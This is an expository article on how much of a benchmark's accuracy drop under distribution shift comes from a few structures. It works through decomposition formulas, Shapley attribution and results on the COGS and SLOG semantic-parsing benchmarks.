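# When a few structures cause most of a benchmark's accuracy drop under distribution shift

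## What a score on a shifted test set averages over

In machine learning, distribution shift is a difference between the data developers use to train a model and the data they use to test it. Models that score well on test items resembling their training data often score much worse on items that differ from it. Researchers usually report this drop as one number, but different patterns of failure can produce the same number. A model may do somewhat worse on nearly every kind of item, or it may do as well as before on most kinds and fail almost completely on a few, such as sentences with one particular grammatical pattern. In the second case, removing those few kinds from the test set would restore most of the score. Which case applies affects how well a benchmark score (the result on a fixed set of test items with an agreed scoring rule) can serve as evidence of a model's general capability.

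### Training data, tests and the accuracy drop

Training data, in the simplest case, is a large collection of inputs, each with its correct output, such as photographs with the names of the objects in them or questions with their answers. Since a model could store those pairs, developers judge it on other inputs. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 400 papers on language processing, describes how researchers in earlier decades usually collected one body of data and split it at random into a training part and a test part. The two parts share no items, and their make-up differs only by chance. Such a test set is called in-distribution (ID). An out-of-distribution (OOD) test set differs from the training data in a way that its makers planned or that someone has observed.

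The probability of meeting input x together with correct output y, written p(x, y), factors into p(x), how often the input turns up, and p(y|x), what counts as correct for that input. In the most common kind of shift in this research, which Hupkes and colleagues call covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. Their example of a change in p(y|x) is the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara. In that case the right answer has changed, and it is unclear what a good model should do. Under covariate shift the right answers stay the same, so it is at least fair to ask why the model no longer produces them.

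Accuracy is the percentage of test items that a model gets right, and the accuracy drop is ID accuracy minus OOD accuracy, in percentage points. A model with 95% on the ID test and 70% on the OOD test has a drop of 25 points.

The drop in accuracy can combine the effect of training on different data with a difference in difficulty between the two test sets. In *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) give the example of a model trained to find wheat heads in photographs of European fields and then tested on North American ones. Farmers plant more densely in some regions than in others, and densely packed heads are harder to pick out. If the North American photographs are harder, part of the drop would remain even for a model trained only on North American data. Where they have enough data, Koh and colleagues therefore prefer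 to compare two models on the same test photographs, one trained only on the original source and the other on a mixture that includes the new source. Most benchmarks lack the data for this, so their users report the difference between the scores on the two test sets.

### Built shifts and found shifts

Some OOD tests are synthetic. For *COGS*, Kim and Linzen (2020) wrote a grammar, a set of rules with probabilities attached, that generates simple English sentences along with their meanings. They sampled 30,000 sentences from it and split them into a training set of 24,000, a development set of 3,000 for use during training, and an ID test of 3,000. They added 155 short examples to the training set, mostly single words with their meanings. They then wrote more grammars, each generating one kind of sentence that the training set lacks, and sampled an OOD test of 21,000 sentences from them.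 Because they wrote all the rules, they know exactly which patterns never occur in training.

Other shifts come from collecting new data. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, returned to Flickr, the photo site that supplied the ImageNet collection of labeled photographs, and repeated the original procedure as closely as they could. They gathered pictures from a similar period and paid online workers to check them using the same instructions. They wanted a test set just like the old one, but it is hard to establish whether they got it because, as they note, nobody has a precise definition of either distribution. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, deliberately changed one thing, the source of the text. They started from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia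 passages, and collected new questions in nearly the same way about New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. This design does not identify which features of a Reddit post might cause a model to make errors.

Some shifts fall between these two kinds. A researcher can take ordinary text and put all the long sentences into the test set, or can write an artificial test for a model trained on natural data. Hupkes and colleagues classify studies by the origin of the shift because it determines how much control the experimenter has, and so what anyone can conclude. Researchers who build a shift know which structures to suspect before they test any model, while those who study a found shift have to list the suspects afterwards and may miss the feature that matters. Large language models make shifts harder to classify because their developers often keep the training data private.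 An outsider then cannot confirm that a supposedly new pattern was absent from that data, even if the test was generated from a carefully designed grammar.

### One sentence and its logical form

Much of the clearest evidence on concentrated drops comes from semantic parsing, the task of turning a sentence into a logical form, which is a formula that states the sentence's meaning. COGS is a benchmark for this task. One of its training sentences is "Noah ate the cake on the plate", and Yao and Koller (2022), in *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models*, print its logical form, here in plain type:

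`*cake(x_3) ; *plate(x_6) ; eat.agent(x_1, Noah) AND eat.theme(x_1, x_3) AND cake.nmod.on(x_3, x_6)`

The numbers are word positions, counted from zero. *Noah* is word 0, *ate* is word 1, *cake* is word 3 and *plate* is word 6. So x_1 stands for the event of eating, x_3 for the cake and x_6 for the plate. The asterisks mark nouns that appear with "the" rather than "a". Noah is the agent of the eating, the one who does it, and the cake is its theme, the thing that undergoes it. The last part links the cake to the plate it is on.

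Now take "The cake on the plate burned". (Kim and Linzen's own test sentence has a table in place of the plate; keeping the plate makes the comparison easier.) By the same conventions the cake is now x_1, the plate is x_4 and the event of burning is x_5. The logical form again attaches the plate to the cake, and its last part makes the cake the theme of the burning:

`burn.theme(x_5, x_1)`

The sentences share almost every word, and both sound normal to an English reader. But in the COGS training set, phrases like "on the plate" attach only to the object of a verb, never to its subject. In the second sentence, "the cake on the plate" is the subject, and the noun directly before *burned* is *plate*. A model that had learned to link a verb to the noun just before it would interpret the sentence as saying that the plate burned, not the cake.

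A structure here is a pattern that one can identify in a test item without looking at the model's answer, such as a prepositional phrase inside the subject. A grammatical structure is also called a construction. Without the condition about the model's answer, "items that are hard for the model" would count as a structure, and attributing an accuracy drop to it would be circular.

COGS also contains test items of a milder sort. In its training set the word *hedgehog* occurs as a subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", and never as an object. The test then has "The baby liked the hedgehog". Sentences of that shape are plentiful in training, and only the pairing of this word with this position is new. Handling such items is lexical generalization. Yao and Koller, rather dismissively, compare it to "smart template filling". Structural generalization is handling a phrase structure, or a depth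 of nesting, that the training data lacks. The burning cake is one case. Another is "Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table on the floor", where one prepositional phrase sits inside another, three levels down; training stops at two levels and the test runs from three to twelve. (Hupkes and colleagues use "structural generalization" for something else, the handling of grammatical form without regard to meaning.)

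The score also depends on the scoring rule. COGS uses exact match, which counts an output as correct only if it equals the reference symbol for symbol. This rule rejects a formula in which the plate burns, which is wrong, but it also rejects a formula that only differs by having x_7 wherever the reference has x_1. Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) point out in *ReCOGS* that these variable names carry no meaning, so renaming them consistently doesn't change what the formula means. On SQuAD, exact match requires the model's answer to equal at least one of the reference answers, and Miller and colleagues also report F1, a softer measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words. Under exact match, a low score on some structure can come from misunderstanding the sentences or from trouble with the notation, and the percentage alone isn't enough to tell these apart.

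### Who sets the proportions

The 21,000 test sentences of COGS cover 21 types, with 1,000 sentences each, so the overall score is the plain average of the 21 per-type accuracies. The types include 18 lexical and 3 structural ones. If a model's mean accuracy is L on the lexical types and S on the structural types, its score is (18L + 3S) / 21.

A model with perfect lexical generalization and no structural generalization would score 18/21, or about 86%, on COGS. In *SLOG*, Li, Donatelli and colleagues (2023) extended COGS with 17 structural types, again with 1,000 test sentences each according to *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026). The same model would score 0% on a test made up of those types. The scores differ only because of how many types of each sort the benchmark makers chose to write. Li and colleagues say they built the new benchmark because people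 overestimate how well models generalize when structural items are scarce. Yao and Koller had already warned that the lexical types dominate the COGS average. The benchmarks remain in use, and *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (2026) lists COGS results by type, which lets a reader recompute the average with other weights.

Using equal numbers of items per type is convenient and gives rare patterns enough items for a stable measurement, but it has little to do with how often people use the patterns. Kim and Linzen checked a corpus of speech addressed to children and found a prepositional phrase attached to the subject of a declarative sentence 13 times, and to the object more than 100 times. Weighting the types by such frequencies makes sense for predicting errors in ordinary use. Equal weights, or no average at all, may be better for learning which rules a model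 has learned. For some of their datasets, Koh and colleagues instead report accuracy on the worst-scoring group, such as a demographic group in a test of whether online comments are toxic.

The score on a single type can itself be an average. The sentences with nested prepositional phrases range from three levels to twelve, and a model might handle the shallow ones but none of the deep ones. Found shifts have the same problem, even though nobody wrote a list of types for them. Miller and colleagues took their Amazon reviews from the "Home and Kitchen" category, which was a reasonable choice, but book reviews would have had a different mix of sentences and perhaps given a different score.

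### What the evidence has to settle

Given an accuracy drop, then, there are three questions to answer, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

Checking whether the drop is concentrated requires a score for each structure on the shifted test, and also on the ID test if the structure occurs there. Each structure's share of the drop can then be compared with its share of the items. The three structural types make up a seventh of the COGS test, so if they contributed a seventh of the drop, it would not be concentrated in them. A related figure is the score after removal, which is the accuracy once every item with the structure is removed. For the imaginary model above, it is 100%.

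Counting the failures doesn't show why those items fail, because structures occur together with other properties. Deeply nested sentences are also long, and they need variable numbers that seldom or never occur in the training outputs. The burning cake example is a cleaner test in one respect, because such sentences can be just as long as those in training, as Yao and Koller observe. Still, an item might fail because the model misinterprets the sentence, because of the answer format, because the training set contains no evidence of the pattern, or because the reference answer is wrong. To separate these causes, an experimenter has to change one and hold the others fixed.

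Kim and Linzen frame the issue in terms of rules. From sentences like the one about Noah, a learner could infer the general rule that any noun phrase can take a prepositional phrase, or the narrow rule that objects can. Both fit the training data perfectly. A model that fails on "The cake on the plate burned" behaves as if it had the narrow rule. This could be read as a serious finding despite the small number of items, since much of what people mean by knowing a language is having general rules. It could also be read as a gap in one artificial training set, which a few more examples might close. Kim and Linzen leave open whether people would infer the general rule if they had never seen a prepositional phrase outside the object.

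## How to calculate a structure's share of the drop

We can calculate the size of the loss on such sentences whichever reading is right. The calculation is simplest when every test item contains exactly one structure from a fixed list, with "everything else" as the last entry.

### Structures that do not overlap

Write w for the fraction of test items that contain a given structure, a for the model's accuracy on those items in the ID test, and b for its accuracy on them in the OOD test. Suppose for now that both tests contain the structures in the same proportions. ID accuracy is then the sum of w × a over all the structures, OOD accuracy is the sum of w × b, and subtracting gives

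`accuracy drop = sum over structures of w × (a − b)`

A structure's contribution to the drop is the fraction of items that contain it multiplied by the loss of accuracy on those items. Its share of the drop is that contribution divided by the total drop. If a structure occurs in 5% of the items and accuracy on them falls by 60 points, it contributes 3 points. A structure that occurs in 60% of the items, with a 5-point fall in accuracy, also contributes 3 points.

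An invented example will serve for much of what follows. A model scores 95% on every structure in the ID test. The OOD test has 1,000 items: 100 contain structure A, another 100 contain structure B, and 800 contain neither. (The same structure can be easy in one test and hard in the other because its items differ in some further way, such as vocabulary or depth of nesting.)

| Kind of item | Items | Correct | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Points of the drop |
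|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 95% | 10% | 8.5 |
| B | 100 | 20 | 95% | 20% | 7.5 |
| Others | 800 | 736 | 95% | 92% | 2.4 |
| All | 1,000 | 766 | 95% | 76.6% | 18.4 |

A and B account for 16.0 of the 18.4 points lost, or 87% of the drop, but make up only 20% of the items. A model that scored 76.6% on every kind of item would have the same drop, but A and B would account for only 20% of it.

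The contributions have sampling error. An accuracy of 10% measured on 100 items has a standard error of 3 points, so A's contribution of 8.5 is uncertain by about 0.3, which hardly matters here. With only ten A items, the same 10% would be based on a single correct answer. A structure's contribution is negative if the model does better on it in the OOD test than in the ID test, and the shares of the other structures then add up to more than 100%.

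### When the two tests mix the structures differently

In practice the proportions usually differ as well. Keep w for a structure's fraction of the OOD items and write v for its fraction of the ID items. ID accuracy is now the sum of v × a. Adding and subtracting the sum of w × a, which is the score the model would get on the OOD mix if it kept its ID accuracy on each structure, gives

`accuracy drop = sum of w × (a − b) + sum of (v − w) × a`

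The added sum is the effect of the changed mix of structures. In the example above, it is zero whatever the proportions in the ID test, because ID accuracy is 95% on every structure.

A change in how often each structure appears can account for the entire drop. For example, suppose a model gets 98% of short sentences and 80% of long ones right on both tests, and long sentences make up 10% of the ID test and half of the OOD test. The model scores 96.2% on the ID test and 89.0% on the OOD test. The 7.2-point drop comes entirely from the larger share of long sentences.

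If the model's accuracy on long sentences also falls to 60% in the OOD test, the OOD score is 79.0% and the drop is 17.2 points. The formula attributes 10.0 points to the loss on long sentences (half the items times 20 points) and 7.2 to the change in mix. An equally valid method weights the losses by the ID proportions and calculates the effect of the mix from the OOD accuracies. The loss on long sentences then contributes 2.0 points (a tenth of the items times 20 points) and the mix 15.2. Both versions add up to 17.2. Demographers have divided differences between two rates in this way since the 1950s, and they also had trouble choosing the weights. OOD weights seem the natural choice when the question is about an OOD score, but readers need to know which weights the analyst used.

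COGS poses a different difficulty. Its structural types never occur in the ID test, so v is zero and a doesn't exist. One way out is to compare every structure with the overall ID accuracy:

`accuracy drop = sum of w × (overall ID accuracy − b)`

This calculation is always arithmetically correct, because the fractions w add up to 1. But it counts a structure in full as part of the drop even if that structure would be hard for any model, however well trained. Koh and colleagues raised the same problem about densely planted wheat.

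### Score after removal, and what to compare it with

Deleting all the A and B items leaves 736 correct answers out of 800, so the score is 92.0% and the remaining drop is 3.0 points. The other items lose 3 points of accuracy either way, but they make up only 80% of the full test, so they contributed only 2.4 points to the original drop. Removal therefore shrinks the drop by 84%, slightly less than A and B's 87% share of it. People easily confuse these two quantities.

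Any claim that a deletion restores the score needs a control, such as deleting the same number of items at random. Deleting 200 random items leaves the score at 76.6% on average, and a single draw is typically within about 0.7 points of that. The rise to 92.0% therefore depends on which items were deleted, not on the smaller size of the test set.

A stricter control is matched removal. If the A and B items are longer than most, an analyst can delete 200 items that are equally long but contain neither structure. If the model gets 92% of those right, as it does for items without A or B in general, the score falls to 72.75%, because most of the deleted answers were correct. Even if the 200 long items included all 64 errors that the model makes outside A and B, deleting them would raise the score only to 78.75%, so length alone can't produce the effect of removing A and B in this example. The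 result may be less clear on a real benchmark, and an analyst has to repeat the comparison for each property that correlates with the structure.

Deleting 200 items that the model answered wrongly would leave 34 of its 234 errors and raise its score to 766 out of 800, or 95.75%, which is higher than the ID score. The same deletion would give the same score for a model whose errors are spread evenly over every kind of item, so the result doesn't show whether the drop is concentrated. This is why a structure must be identifiable without looking at the model's answer. It is easy to make a milder version of this mistake by reading through the errors, noticing a pattern, and then computing the pattern's share on those same items. The share will be biased because some of the pattern will be due to chance. Defining the structure on one half of the test and computing its share on the other half removes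 most of this bias. Automated searches for failing subsets need the same precaution.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) makes some of these choices part of a statistical test. Before the analysis, an expert sets the smallest subgroup size and the smallest loss that matter. The test then checks whether any subgroup above that size has lost more than that amount. In the paper's example, a model for predicting hospital readmissions is 85% accurate in one hospital and 83% in another. The average drop of 2 points could hide a harmful loss for some group of patients, or there may be no such group.

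Any structure deleted from the OOD test must also be deleted from the ID test. In the main example, the ID score is 95% with or without A and B, so this makes no difference. But it matters for a structure C that makes up 200 of the 1,000 items in each test and on which the model scores 50% in both. If the model scores 95% on the other ID items and 85% on the other OOD items, its overall scores are 86% and 78%, a drop of 8 points. Deleting C from the OOD test alone raises that score to 85% and reduces the apparent drop to 1 point, which wrongly suggests that C caused nearly all of it. Deleting C from both tests leaves scores of 95% and 85%, a drop of 10 points. C contributed nothing to the original drop because the model did equally badly on it in both tests.

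### Items that contain both structures

Real sentences often contain several structures. In a variant of the main example, 50 items contain only A, 50 contain only B, 50 contain both, and 850 contain neither. The model gets 10% of the A-only items right, 20% of the B-only items, none of the items with both, and 92% of the rest. It scores 79.7%, a drop of 15.3 points. The A-only items account for 4.25 points of the drop, the B-only items for 3.75, the items with both for 4.75, and the rest for 2.55.

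Removing every item that contains A accounts for 9.0 points of the drop, and then removing the remaining B items accounts for another 3.75. If B is removed first, it accounts for 8.5 points and A for only 4.25. A's share of the drop is therefore 59% in one order and 28% in the other, and the data give no reason to prefer either order. Adding the figures for removing each structure first doesn't work either, because 9.0 and 8.5 add up to 17.5, which is more than the whole drop.

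The Shapley value is a standard way to settle this. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among the players. Let V(S) be the number of points lost on items that contain at least one structure from the set S. Then

`credit for A = average, over all orders, of V(A and the structures before it) − V(the structures before it)`

Two structures can be ordered in two ways, so the credit for A is the average of 9.0 and 4.25, or 6.625 points, and the credit for B is the average of 3.75 and 8.5, or 6.125. The credits add up to 12.75, the points lost on all items with A or B. The structures split the 4.75 points from the shared items equally. The same averaging would settle the earlier question about weights, giving 6.0 points for the loss on long sentences and 11.2 for the mix. Ten structures have more than 3.6 million orders but only 1,024 sets S to evaluate.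 For longer lists, analysts usually sample rather than evaluate every set.

The equal split is a convention, and it can mislead. If the model had kept its 95% accuracy on A-only and B-only items and failed only on items with both, the Shapley values would be 2.375 points each. That suggests two moderately harmful structures, although neither does any harm alone. Listing "A together with B" as its own structure would be more informative. It would also make the categories non-overlapping again, so the simple formula would apply. However, the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of structures, and most combinations will contain too few items to measure.

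### Published methods for dividing a change in performance

Several research groups have worked on a more general version of this problem, mostly using patient records or census data. Their models predict an outcome y from a set of features x. They measure performance by a loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse; if a wrong answer counts 1 and a right one 0, the average loss is just the error rate. In their terms, loss can rise between a source and a target population because the mix of inputs p(x) changes or because the relation between input and output p(y|x) changes. Singh and colleagues write this as a sum of two parts, here in words:

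`changed input mix: the source loss for each input, averaged over target inputs, minus the same averaged over source inputs`

`changed relation: the target loss minus the source loss for each input, averaged over target inputs`

This is the formula for tests with different proportions, applied to individual inputs instead of structures. On COGS, the correct logical form of a sentence never changes, so a fixed model has the same loss on a given sentence in both tests, and the formula attributes the whole drop to the change in input mix. That is correct but not very useful for finding which sentences are responsible. The formula for structures can show a loss within a structure even under pure covariate shift, because each structure groups many sentences and the two tests can draw different ones.

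A second problem is that one can only compare the source loss and the target loss for inputs that occur in both populations. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by defining a shared distribution, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both. They estimate it by training a second model, a classifier, to guess which population an input came from. Inputs that the classifier can't place confidently are the shared ones. The rise in loss then has three parts:

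- moving from the source inputs to the shared inputs, with the source relation between input and output;
- switching to the target relation while keeping the shared inputs;
- moving from the shared inputs to the target inputs, with the target relation.

The last part is large when the model does badly on inputs that it rarely or never met in training.

Cai and colleagues tested this on a model that predicts whether a person has a job. They trained it on census data from West Virginia, where its accuracy was 70%, and applied it to Maryland, where its accuracy was 61%. The three parts of the drop came to 0.78, 6.29 and 1.35 percentage points. The standard error of the first is nearly as large as the estimate, so most of the measurable loss lies in the second, the changed relation between the features and employment. That relation changed because they had deliberately left education out of the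 features, and people in Maryland tend to have more of it. A new model that included education reached 70% in Maryland. When they trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and tested it on the whole population, the last part accounted for 17.21 points and the other two for almost nothing, as one would hope.

Their experiment with satellite images shows how much the division depends on how the inputs are described. Cai and colleagues compared an ordinary image classifier with one trained by DANN, a method that pushes a network to make its representations of source and target images indistinguishable. They used each network's own representation as the description of its inputs. The two networks lost about the same amount on later images, 7.4 and 7.0 points. For the ordinary network, nearly all of the loss counted as a change in the mix of inputs. For the DANN network, 5.29 points counted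 as a change in the relation between the inputs and the right answers. DANN had made the inputs look alike, but the right answers no longer followed from the representation in the same way.

The method can use any description of an item, including a structure label. But it only measures losses that are averages over items, so it can't be used for worst-group accuracy, and it is invalid if the two populations share no inputs. Grammar-based tests can easily run into this second limit. If the source data never contains a prepositional phrase inside the subject, a classifier can spot every sentence that has one, and there is no shared region in which to compare the two populations.

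*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) divides the change in performance more finely than into "inputs" and "relation". The method assumes that the causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which others, is known and that every variable in it is observed. The graph breaks the population down into pieces, such as the distribution of age or the distribution of vital signs given age. The method switches some of the pieces to their target versions and estimates the model's performance on this hybrid population by reweighting source data. It then averages the effect of switching each piece over the possible orders of switching, which gives the piece's Shapley value. These values can be positive or negative, and they add up to the total change.

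In one case study, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on records from Midwestern hospitals to predict deaths in intensive care, then applied it to records from Southern hospitals. They measured performance by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so higher is worse. The score rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to the change in patients' ages. They had deliberately removed some older patients from the training data, so they knew this shift was present, but not how large its share should be. Adding older patients to the training data then reduced the performance drop by 36.6%, so the attribution was useful for choosing a repair but didn't exactly predict its effect.

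The causal graph is a strong assumption, and Zhang and colleagues use a small example to show why they make it. In one case, x causes y and the average of x rises; in the other, y causes x and the average of y rises. With suitable numbers, a simple linear model's loss increases by the same amount in both cases. All of the increase should be attributed to x in the first case and to y in the second, but an analyst cannot tell from the performance figures which case holds.

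*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that only requires the user to divide the variables into a baseline group, such as demographics, and the rest. The method first calculates the contributions of shifts in the distribution of the baseline variables, the distribution of the other variables given the baseline, and the relation between the variables and the outcome. It then computes a Shapley value for each variable within the last two of these, with confidence intervals. These Shapley values are in different units from the quantities above. Each is the fraction of the variation in performance changes across groups that a shift in the variable could account for, much like the R² of a regression, so it can't be read as a number of accuracy points.

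They applied it to two drops of similar size. A model for predicting readmissions, trained on a hospital's general patients, fell from 70% to 53% accuracy on patients with heart failure, mainly because the mix of inputs changed. Nearly every variable had a significantly different average in the two groups, so comparing averages would have flagged almost all of them. The detailed values singled out two diagnoses, one for drug-induced or toxic conditions and one for mental and substance use disorders in remission, although the confidence intervals were too wide to rank them. A model for predicting public health insurance fell from 84% accuracy in Nebraska to 66% in Louisiana, mainly because of the changed relation, and income contributed far more than any other variable. In both cases the loss is concentrated in particular variables, whereas a structure's share of the drop concerns groups of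 items.

*SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) works with groups of items, but it explains changes in a model's average prediction, such as the proportion of loan applicants it approves, rather than changes in accuracy. Bewley and colleagues explain why subgroup proportions are poorly suited to Shapley values. Suppose four subgroups have proportions 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, and only the 0.1 changes to its new value of 0.3. The proportions now add up to 1.2, so the others have to shrink, and there are infinitely many ways to shrink them, each with different Shapley values. The same objection applies to the mix term for structures, which makes sense as a total but can't be divided among the structures in a unique way. Bewley and colleagues instead use conditional probabilities, such as the proportion of employed people who earn under $50,000, because each can change while the others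 stay fixed. They take the subgroups from a decision tree, a model that sorts items by a series of yes-or-no questions.

Unless the model is a single tree, the method leaves some of the change unexplained, and they report that part separately. Across 250 shifts between US states and years in census data, with seven conditional probabilities per explanation, the unexplained part averaged below 6% for every type of model they tried. They suggest that the method would also work for the average of other quantities. But using it for accuracy would not suit the question here. In the main example, with equal proportions in both tests, only the model's accuracy within each group changes, so all 18.4 points would end up in the unexplained part.

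These methods can locate a loss, but they can't identify its cause. For the employment model, the calculation pointed to a changed relation between features and employment, but thinking of education as a possible explanation required knowledge of the two states. Feng and colleagues asked clinicians about the two diagnoses and learned that substance use is a major cause of heart failure at that hospital. For income in Louisiana, they offer only a guess about the cost of living. Shares computed for sentence structures have the same limit. If 80 of the 90 apparent errors on A in the main example came from faulty references, correcting the references would cut A's contribution from 8.5 points to 0.5 without any change to the model.

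## Benchmarks generated from a grammar: COGS and SLOG

Faulty reference answers are unlikely in a benchmark like COGS, because the grammar that generates each sentence also determines its logical form. The grammar also makes counting easier, because every test item belongs to exactly one type. The formula for non-overlapping structures therefore applies, and a table of scores by type provides nearly all of its inputs.

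### The types in COGS and the first results

Nine of the 18 lexical types give a word a new grammatical role. For example, the training set has *shark* only as an isolated word paired with its meaning, and the test set has "A shark examined the child". Six types change the form of a verb, so a model trained on "The crocodile blessed William" must interpret "A muffin was blessed". The last three pair a noun with a verb that gives it a new part in the event. A cobra is the agent in "A cobra helped a dog", but it is the theme in "The cobra froze" because the freezing happens to it. The training set often has only one example of the word being tested.

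The structural types include prepositional phrases inside the subject, nested prepositional phrases, and nested clauses, as in "Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced". The nested clauses have the same training depths and the same test depths as the nested prepositional phrases.

Kim and Linzen trained two kinds of network on COGS from scratch: a Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and an LSTM, an older design that processes a sentence word by word. All the networks scored between 96% and 99% on the ID test. On the OOD test, the Transformer averaged 35%, an LSTM that read in one direction 32%, and an LSTM that read in both directions 16%. Scores from runs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples, had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points.

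All the models scored zero or nearly zero on the structural types, but the Transformer also got most of the lexical items wrong. If it failed every structural item, those items account for 14.3 of the 65 points it lost, or 22%, which isn't much more than their 14% share of the test. So in 2020 the drop on COGS was spread over most of the benchmark.

Some of the loss on nested sentences may come from the length of their logical forms rather than from the shift. The Transformer got only 13% right even on ID items whose logical forms exceeded 95 symbols, so its near-zero score on nested prepositional phrases was at most 13 points lower. The one-directional LSTM provides better evidence that the shift itself reduces accuracy, since it scored 68% on the long ID items and 2% on nested prepositional phrases. Kim and Linzen also found that 90.3% of the wrong outputs for the two nesting types ended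 too early, while only 0.5% were correct except for the variable numbers.

### How the errors on COGS became concentrated

By 2022, researchers were using models that had been pretrained, meaning trained on large amounts of ordinary text, before being trained on COGS. Two of these, T5 and BART, are sequence-to-sequence models, which read one string of symbols and write another, with no built-in representation of phrases or trees. Yao and Koller trained both on COGS and compared the results with published ones. The figures below are exact-match percentages from their table, averaged over five runs for the models they trained themselves. The last column is calculated from the others.

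| Model | Phrase inside subject | Nested clauses | Nested prepositional phrases | 18 lexical types | Overall | Structural types' share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 73 | 63 | 38% |
| BART | 0 | 0 | 12 | 91 | 79 | 64% |
| T5 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 97 | 83 | 84% |

With 1,000 items per type, T5 gets 2,910 of the 3,000 structural items wrong and 540 (3%) of the 18,000 lexical items. The structural types make up 14% of the items but account for 84% of the errors (2,910 of 3,450). Because the published scores are rounded to whole numbers, the true share could be a couple of points higher or lower. The row for the original baseline is labeled with Kim and Linzen's paper, but its 63% is far above the 35% reported there, so it presumably comes from a later, better-trained version.

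The structural types' share of the errors equals their share of the drop only if ID accuracy is 100%. If T5 scored 99% on the ID test, its loss on the lexical types would be 2 points instead of 3, and the structural types' share of the drop would rise to 89%. A one-point uncertainty in the ID score matters this much because T5 loses so little accuracy on the lexical types.

Deleting the three structural types raises T5's score from 83% to 97%. As a control, deleting three average lexical types would lower it to about 81%. Deleting the structural types brings the original baseline to 73%, still far below its ID accuracy. All these models fail on the same three types, but deleting those types restores the score only for models that do well on the other types.

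Errors became more concentrated in the structural types almost entirely because lexical errors fell. Between the original baseline and T5, wrong lexical items dropped from 4,860 to 540, while wrong structural items dropped only from 3,000 to 2,910. The structural types can therefore make up a larger share of errors even when a model handles them slightly better. A model with a higher overall score may also be no better on these types. T5 beats BART by 4 points overall, but it averages 3% on the three structural types and BART averages 4%, a difference too small to mean much.

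Models can produce the reference answers to the structural items. In Yao and Koller's table, the AM-Parser scored 78% on phrases inside the subject, 100% on nested clauses and 99% on nested prepositional phrases. This program uses a neural network to predict each word's grammatical type and the links between words, then combines them into a meaning using hand-written rules. One sequence-to-sequence model also reached 100% on every type, after its developers added generated examples with deeper nesting to its training data.

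### The 17 types in SLOG

Li and colleagues kept the three structural types from COGS for SLOG and added 14 new ones. Several of the new types combine constructions that the COGS training set lacks, so they enlarged the training set to 32,755 examples. The larger set includes relative clauses attached to objects, as in "Noah saw the cat that froze", and simple questions such as "Who saw the cat?" and "What did Emma see?". The test set uses these constructions in new positions, such as relative clauses that modify the subject and questions about the recipient of a gift, as in "Who did Noah give the cake to?".

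Questions and relative clauses of this kind contain a gap, a position where a phrase is understood although it appears elsewhere. In "What did Emma see?", *what* comes first but fills the role of the thing seen, which would normally follow the verb. Linguists say that the question extracts the object. The phrase can be far from its gap, as in "What did Emma say that the cat found?".

For nesting, the SLOG training set contains depths 0 to 2 and depth 4, and the test set contains depth 3 and depths 5 to 12. Because training includes depth 4, a failure at depth 3 can't be explained by the sentence being deeper than anything in training. SLOG also adds center embedding, in which each clause interrupts the one around it: "Eva saw the mouse that the cat that the dog chased held." People rarely use more than two levels of center embedding in speech or writing, but Li and colleagues include twelve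 because they want to test which rules a model has learned rather than reproduce human memory limits.

They tested T5, the AM-Parser, a Transformer trained from scratch, and the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's language model. All four scored above 99% on the ID test. The table gives OOD accuracy in percent for three of them, averaged over five runs. The Transformer trained from scratch averaged 27.1%.

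| Type of test item | T5 | LLaMA | AM-Parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested prepositional phrases, depth 3 | 93.1 | 98.9 | 100.0 |
| Nested prepositional phrases, depth 5–12 | 16.6 | 20.6 | 100.0 |
| Nested clauses, depth 3 | 60.9 | 98.1 | 100.0 |
| Nested clauses, depth 5–12 | 5.3 | 12.1 | 100.0 |
| Center embedding, depth 3 | 64.1 | 50.7 | 100.0 |
| Center embedding, depth 5–12 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.5 |
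| Prepositional phrase in indirect object | 53.8 | 71.2 | 90.4 |
| Prepositional phrase in subject | 0.8 | 28.9 | 57.6 |
| Relative clause in indirect object | 36.6 | 55.0 | 74.4 |
| Relative clause in subject | 0.2 | 29.5 | 55.8 |
| Relative clause with indirect object extracted | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Question about subject, active verb | 98.1 | 93.3 | 99.8 |
| Question about subject, passive verb | 100.0 | 15.3 | 100.0 |
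| Question about direct object of a verb like *give* | 98.5 | 8.6 | 29.4 |
| Question about indirect object | 0.4 | 73.5 | 41.4 |
| Question containing a modified noun | 36.8 | 20.8 | 55.6 |
| Question about part of an embedded clause | 24.9 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Overall | 40.6 | 40.1 | 70.8 |

T5's three worst types on SLOG are deep center embedding, relative clauses with an extracted indirect object, and relative clauses in the subject. T5 fails almost every item in these types, but they contain only 30% of its errors. Deleting them raises its score from 40.6% to 49.3%. One would have to delete 13 of the 17 types to reach the 97% that T5 attains on COGS after three deletions.

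A share of 30% is also the most that any three types could have here. The largest share occurs when a model fails every item in the group, so

`largest possible share of errors = fraction of items / overall error rate`

Three of the 17 types make up 17.6% of the items, and T5 gets 59.4% of all items wrong, so three types can account for at most 29.7% of its errors (17.6 / 59.4). A low share may therefore only mean that the model makes many errors on the other types.

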